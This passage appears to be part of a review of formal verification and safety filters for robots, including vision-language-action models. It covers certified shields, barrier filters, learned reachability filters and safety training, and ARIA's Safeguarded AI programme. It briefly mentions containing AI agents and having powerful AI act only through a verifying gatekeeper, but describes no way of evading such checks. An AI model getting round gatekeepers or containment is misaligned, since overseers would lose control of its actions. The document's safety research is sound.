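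In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. His main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software would run without internal errors, but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent. Dickson adds that driverless cars, despite heavy investment, have no formal guarantee against crashing.

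Dickson considers it hopeless, in the near term, to model threats that involve living things. Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove that a machine that makes DNA to order will not produce anything harmful. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing, since a research project lasting several years had mapped only a millionth of a human brain.

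The co-author replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature, and it needs only rough starting data. For a virus, one could check whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, which requires modelling a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius rather than a whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but such false alarms, which HyTech also produced, may be acceptable for a DNA machine.

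In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that biology is ready for proofs like this, because much of the RNA in the human body is still unidentified and the calculations would require quantum chemistry. The narrower check also covers only one way to cause harm. Dickson mentions another, which is to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

The robot proofs support parts of both positions. Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations at best, and only over short periods. The time limit is too pessimistic, because the ground robot's invariant holds for an unlimited time. That proof also shows that a sound model can be simple, since it assumes nothing about the obstacles except their maximum speed. But a sound model can also restrict the robot or make a safety proof fail. Once obstacles might move, the same robot had to slow to a crawl in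 a doorway. Several of the racing car's networks can't be proved safe in a model that allows laser rays to go missing, because they crash in it.

For robots, the dispute is over whether a model's assumptions can be cautious enough to be true and still let the robot do useful work. The reply limits the approach to fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic. It excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. A warehouse robot behind a fence falls within these limits, but a household robot that takes orders from a family mostly does not.

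Dickson does not object to formal models that only estimate failure rates. According to the reply, there is something between an estimate and certainty, such as a proof that the probability of overheating is at most 1 per cent. The adaptive filter for trains, with its safety budget, already gives this type of guarantee. Purely statistical evidence requires much more testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million hours, a team must run the system for about three million hours without one. Fulton and colleagues add that even a slight change to the system means starting again, which would apply every time somebody retrained a VLA.

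### Proofs written by AI

AI systems have become much better at writing machine-checked proofs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that their success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark for theorem proving, rose from 26 to 63 per cent within a year. In *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme's plan from May 2026, Nora Ammann calls for tools that let AI agents work on proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

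The early robot proofs took a lot of human work, because people had to supply invariants and guide the provers by hand. AI agents could take over much of this work. Users don't have to trust the agents, because a proof checker examines every step regardless of who wrote it. The same division of labour can help with barrier certificates, which are hard to find but easier to check. Ammann proposes letting AI search for such certificates while a small, trusted program checks them.

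The theorem about the water tank is useful only if a real pump stops within two seconds of the signal, which a proof checker can't verify. A theorem about whole numbers doesn't depend on anything outside mathematics. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to examine these most carefully.

Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proving theorems, but would not help with modelling and specification until it was too late. The progress on miniF2F supports the first half of the prediction. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* contradicts the second half. It predicts that AI assistants will draft models, suggest corrections and produce counterexamples, while experts keep the models readable enough to check. Such an assistant might well have flagged the possibility that laser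 rays bounce away from a shiny wall, but the researchers would still have had to measure in the hallway how often this happens.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas described here. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI can do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

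The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI because ordinary AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for that team went to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write and check models and proofs. The toolkit's scope grew from the control of physical systems to software, computer hardware and other fields.

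According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems but let existing projects run to their scheduled end. One of those projects models drug makers' supply chains. The page lists eight newer projects, all in cybersecurity, whose goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser.

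ARIA gives urgency and speed as its reasons. The agency had worked on the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both useful and harmful applications might not become openly available, and it says recent progress has disproved this. It adds that attacks on infrastructure are becoming easier, and that results arrive faster in information technology than in physical engineering. ARIA does not concede Dickson's point about modelling the world in these reasons, but that objection has least force in software, because a program's code is already an almost exact description of what the program does. Software is also where verification has the best practical record. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

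As of December 2026, ARIA is inviting proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams build the software in eight-week cycles, and a separate group then attacks it. Ammann's plan mentions robots that work among people only in a long list of possible applications.

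## Robots run by vision-language-action models: what can still be proved

No verifier can analyse a whole VLA, so researchers have tried to prove properties of a smaller component that has final control over the robot's movements. The scope of such a proof depends partly on how the VLA produces its commands.

### From an instruction to a movement

The decoder, the last part of a VLA, can produce commands in several ways. Some decoders in the survey by Li and colleagues divide the range of each command, such as the hand's sideways speed, into intervals, and the model picks an interval as it would pick the next word. OpenVLA, the seven-billion-parameter model on which researchers have tested most attacks and defences, works this way. Other decoders output the speeds directly, or start from random numbers and refine them into commands.

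Many models produce a chunk of several actions from a single observation of the scene, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before it observes the scene again. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes chunks as a compromise that makes the motion more stable and the computation faster. With ten actions per chunk and 20 actions per second, the robot moves for half a second on old information. A safety check that runs once per chunk also misses any change during that half second, so a filter should check every action against fresh sensor readings.

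Most VLAs learn by imitation. Training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the actions people took in recorded demonstrations. This objective contains no safety requirement and does not distinguish between harmless and dangerous departures from the demonstrations.

### A small network that chooses the action

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a design that splits the robot's policy in two. A large controller condenses the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 neurons, uses this list and readings from simple sensors to choose the action.

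One version uses SmolVLA, an existing VLA with about 256 million parameters. It condenses the output that SmolVLA would normally pass to its own decoder into 16 numbers. Together with 11 sensor readings, these give the safety module 27 inputs. The module has about 2,000 parameters, which is well within what a verifier can handle.

FEARL requires the module to obey its safety rules for every possible summary, so the proof does not depend on which internal numbers can occur in a given situation. The rules therefore hold even if the large model mistakes a wall for a doorway. This works because a function forces each number in the summary into the range from −1 to 1, so the verifier has a bounded set of values to check.

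In the indoor task, a wheeled Stretch 2 robot drives to a coloured region named in the instruction. It can turn left, turn right or drive forward. Its safety sensor is a laser scanner reduced to 11 rays, 18 degrees apart across the front half-circle, with a range of 3 m. The module must follow five rules. For example, it must not choose "forward" if the rays pointing ahead measure 0.2 m or less, and it must not choose "forward" or "turn left" if the rays on the left measure 0.2 m or less.

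Before the robot is used, a program called ε-ProVe divides the module's inputs into boxes and certifies those in which the module appears to obey the rules. While the robot runs, a shield allows every action the module takes on an input in a certified box. It checks all other actions and replaces any that break a rule.

| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Time | Success, no shield | Success, shield | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Actions replaced |
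|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a disc around a square | 99.4% | 23 seconds | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 minutes | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 minutes | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% |
| Four-legged robot outdoors | 82.7% | 55 minutes | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% |

Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, which is fair for three of the tasks, but the VLA succeeded about one-seventh less often with the shield. The shield prevented violations in 2.7 per cent of runs, while the success rate fell by 11.9 percentage points. Runs with a collision had already counted as failures, so the shield must also have caused many runs to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The certified share was a poor predictor of this loss, since it was higher for the VLA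 than for the custom controller.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate is probabilistic. With 99.99 per cent confidence, the module breaks a rule in at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region by volume. The shield does not check actions in the certified region, so any that break a rule would reach the motors.

A small share of the volume need not be a small share of the robot's time. Corsi and colleagues prove that the rate of violations is at most

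0.005 × d × c,

where c is the certified share and d measures how strongly the robot's time is concentrated in one part of the input space. If it were spread evenly over all inputs, d would be 1. The custom indoor controller and its sensor supply 23 inputs. If the robot used only three quarters of the range of each, it would visit about 0.13 per cent of the space, and d would be at least 750. The limit would then be about 300 per cent, which rules out nothing.

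The certified share also includes inputs where there is nothing to prove because no rule applies. Outdoors, the rules apply only when the robot is within 2 m of an edge and roughly facing towards or away from it, and these inputs make up a quarter of the input space. If the other three quarters all count as certified, the certificate covers less than a third of the inputs where a rule applies. For the disc, rules apply in 36 per cent of the space, and the certificate covers at least 98 per cent of that part.

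The rules apply to single actions, and obeying them does not guarantee a safe journey. Outdoors, they forbid "forward" near an edge only if the robot is heading within 45 degrees of straight toward the edge. A robot heading 50 degrees away from that direction, and far from the other edges, can drive out of the area without breaking any rule.

Indoors, the rules can also leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose the robot faces a flat wall 21 cm away. The rules allow it to drive forward, and one step takes it 6 cm closer. The rays 36 degrees to either side now measure 18 cm, so the rules forbid both turns as well as "forward". The robot has no other actions, so the shield has nothing permitted to substitute. The shield for the robot near the pit avoided this problem because its designers first computed the states from which the robot could stay safe forever. An invariant like the ground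 robot's would also avoid it here, but would require equations for the robot's motion, which FEARL's proof does not use.

### Eighteen runs on a real floor

Corsi and colleagues also tested a physical Stretch 2 in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 m. Its controller received only the instruction, without an overhead picture. They certified 77.1 per cent of the module's inputs. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times and never collided. In 18 runs without the shield, it also reached its goal 11 times, but five runs ended in a collision.

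These results are good evidence that the shield helps, because if the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall among the unshielded runs only about 2 per cent of the time. The results are still weak evidence of how safe the robot is, since a robot that collided in 15 per cent of its runs would have a 5 per cent chance of completing 18 without a collision.

The 97.6 per cent confidence stated for this certificate is also puzzling. ε-ProVe tests random points in each box. Suppose the module breaks a rule in 0.5 per cent of a box. The researchers used 3,500 points in the simulations, which would all miss the fault about once in 40 million attempts. For the physical robot they used 100 points, which would all miss it 61 per cent of the time. That doesn't fit the stated confidence, unless the program relies on more than these samples.

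The guarantee also depends on the laser scanner. If a ray and its neighbours return no signal, the software records 3 m, the longest possible distance. The racing car crashed because of such readings. The software also averages up to five scans, taken ten times a second. If a person steps in front of a robot that has been measuring 3 m, the average takes about half a second to fall below 0.2 m, because all five scans must show the person. The scanner measures only in a single horizontal plane, so it can miss a tabletop above that plane.

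Corsi and colleagues write that the safety guarantees still hold on hardware as long as the sensors are properly calibrated. Calibration would not help with a deflected ray. In one case the robot's position tracker failed, but the robot still avoided obstacles because the shield does not use the tracker. This is an advantage of basing the rules on a separate, simple sensor.

### A barrier filter on a robot arm

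FEARL's robots choose among three or four movements. A VLA that moves an arm outputs continuous speeds, and the obstacles are objects on a table. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, leave such a VLA unchanged and correct its commands with a control-barrier filter like the one for cruise control. Their system, AEGIS, has to work out the obstacle's position and shape from images:

1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, reads the instruction and names the single object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
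2. An object detector finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the pixels in the box into points in space.
4. A program discards the fifth of the points furthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster, and encloses it in the smallest possible ellipsoid.

The instruction matters because a filter that treated every object as an obstacle would also keep the hand away from the bowl it is supposed to pick up.

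A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand. The filter applies the cruise-control condition to the gap h between the two, this time with γ set to 10 per second:

ḣ ≥ −10h.

The hand may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when the gap is 5 cm, and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm. The filter acts 20 times a second, so the hand can cover at most half of the remaining gap before the next correction. Each correction takes 0.36 milliseconds, about a fiftieth of the time the VLA needs.

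Under the theorem, the hand never hits the obstacle if the system has identified the right object, both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent, and the hand moves exactly as commanded. The theorem holds for any VLA and any instruction.

The fourth step undermines the theorem's assumption. If measured points are spread evenly along a thin stick 30 cm long, discarding the furthest fifth removes the points within 3 cm of each end. The smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points then leaves both tips outside it. The step removes stray measurements, but a cautious proof would require enlarging the ellipsoid afterwards.

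Hu and colleagues tested the filter on 1,600 simulated episodes with the VLA π₀.₅. It raised the share of episodes without collisions from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent, and from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent when the hand could move but not rotate. They attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the system misidentified, misplaced or made too small, and to parts of the arm other than the hand, which the filter does not cover. So in roughly three episodes out of ten, either the theorem's conditions failed or the collision lay outside its scope.

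The filter raised the average success rate from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, because a robot that knocks things over often blocks its own way. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues observed that a correction can lift the robot's hand to heights that rarely occur in the VLA's training data, after which the VLA may behave erratically. The same effect may explain why SmolVLA succeeded less often with FEARL's shield. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this problem with more varied demonstrations, so that the training data include the kinds of states a filter pushes the robot into.

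### Reachability inside a learned model

Many tasks require a robot to touch things, so the safety requirement can't be to avoid contact. A robot that takes an open bag of sweets off a table has to touch the bag, and the accident to prevent is a spill. No simple formula defines a spill, and no practical set of equations describes the bag and its contents. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used neural networks in place of both and then applied the reachability method from the aircraft game.

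One network, the world model, condenses the camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how an action changes it. A second network, trained on images that people had labelled, gives z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible. A third learns the value

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over the robot's actions. As in the aircraft game, a negative value means that the robot can no longer prevent a failure. The filter takes over when the value predicted for a proposed action falls below a small positive limit.

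A simulated task shows why the difference between ℓ and V matters in practice. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one unsafe sequence of 28 steps, ℓ registered a failure only at the end, when the blocks had fallen, while V was negative by step 14, when they began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding a single obstacle, for which a grid solution exists. Working from images, the filter avoided a collision in 240 of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable. A filter given the car's true position avoided collisions in 246. In the block task, the share of runs with a toppled block fell from 36 to 20 per cent.

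For the bag of sweets, the researchers recorded 1,300 attempts by a real arm. They made the arm spill the contents in 150 of these, because the world model can only predict kinds of accident that occur in its data. They then applied the filter to a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out.

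The filter also worked with bags of other colours. It failed with two of three kinds from another brand, whose bags were stiffer and whose contents had different weights. The researchers suspect that the network recognised the new bags as bags but predicted their movement wrongly. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a follow-up, starts from this weakness, since both the filter's training and its decisions rely on futures predicted by the world model.

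An exact solution for V would guarantee safety only inside the world model. The method doesn't achieve even that, because z has almost 100,000 numbers in the bag experiment and a third network can only approximate V. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances". It keeps the aircraft game's way of calculating, which evidently prevents many accidents, but not the guarantee. AEGIS still has a theorem whose conditions someone can at least check, by comparing an ellipsoid with the object it is supposed to enclose, whereas nobody can check in the same way whether the unlabelled numbers in z describe a bag correctly.

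### Training for safety

Other researchers give up proof and try to make the VLA itself behave more safely. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a household robot in simulation to maximize reward while keeping the average number of violations below a limit. The violations include getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down objects such as a knife balanced on an edge, and touching a hot stove.

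None of the proved filters covers all of these. Training can cover them all because the simulator records what happens to every object, so a program can count a fallen knife without recognising it in an image. On the real robot, the VLA has to recognise the knife itself.

The table compares the trained robot with one that started from the same model but learned only to complete its tasks.

| Task | Average violations, task training only | Average violations, SafeVLA | Success, task training only | Success, SafeVLA |
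|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Picking up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Finding and fetching an object | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

Total violations fell by 84 per cent without reducing task success. But eight violations per fetching task are still far too many for a kitchen, and the number rose to 15 when the experimenters changed the colours in the scene. A limit on the average number of violations is also a weak requirement, because a policy limited to an average of one per run can meet it with 99 perfect runs and one run with 100 violations.

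Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that penalties of this kind often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. They instead train the VLA with a learned reachability value, so that it pursues its task where it can stay safe and concentrates on recovering near unsafe states. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores. They report 57 per cent lower safety costs on average and a success rate 13 percentage points above SafeVLA's, but again give no proof of safety.

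### Learned checks before each movement

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a second network to check each chunk of five actions before the robot carries it out. If the check rejects a chunk, the VLA generates another, up to a fixed number of attempts. In tests, the check let through 2 per cent of bad chunks and rejected 4.9 per cent of good ones. Across 40,000 simulated episodes, it raised the average success rate from 30.8 to 37.6 per cent. Choosing at random among several proposed chunks brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from how the check selected them.

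The check is less of a safety device than it appears. A chunk counts as "bad" if another learned network expected it to lead to a poor result, such as a clumsy grasp or a collision. The check is off for the first 20 steps. If it rejects every proposal, the robot still carries out the one with the best score, whereas a ground robot with a proved monitor would brake. Sun and colleagues chose this rule to keep the robot moving, which suits their aim of completing more tasks. Each check takes about 0.18 seconds, and the checks and extra proposals together raise the average time per decision from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds.

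A robot could combine learned and proved methods, for example by using SafeVLA's training with a barrier filter. The filter would guarantee a minimum distance from one named obstacle, provided its assumptions held, and the training would make other accidents less frequent.

### A glass near the edge of a table

Corsi and colleagues' method cannot handle some requirements, such as their example that a robot should not put a glass down near the edge of a table. The laser readings are the same whether the glass is 2 cm or 20 cm from the edge. AEGIS would not stop the robot either, because nothing collides.

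An engineer could write a rule for this case, such as "release a glass only if its base is at least 10 cm from every edge". If the robot's measurements of the glass and the edge were each accurate to within 1 cm, a filter that required a measured distance of at least 12 cm could provably enforce the rule. As with the toaster, the difficult part is recognising the object. Different objects also need different rules, since a folded towel may safely lie at the edge, while a pan on a stove may be dangerous only because its handle sticks out.

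A latent filter could learn from pictures of broken glasses, but here the glass doesn't break until somebody brushes against it, an hour after the robot places it badly. A world model with a horizon of a few seconds would predict no failure, so a person would have to label the placement itself as unsafe.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the reachability approach to a filter that takes such requirements as sentences. It also tests how well eleven vision-language models detect whether a robot arm has failed. A user could then type "keep glasses away from the edge" instead of collecting new pictures of accidents. Whether the robot followed the rule would depend on how well a network matched "glass", "away" and "edge" to the scene.
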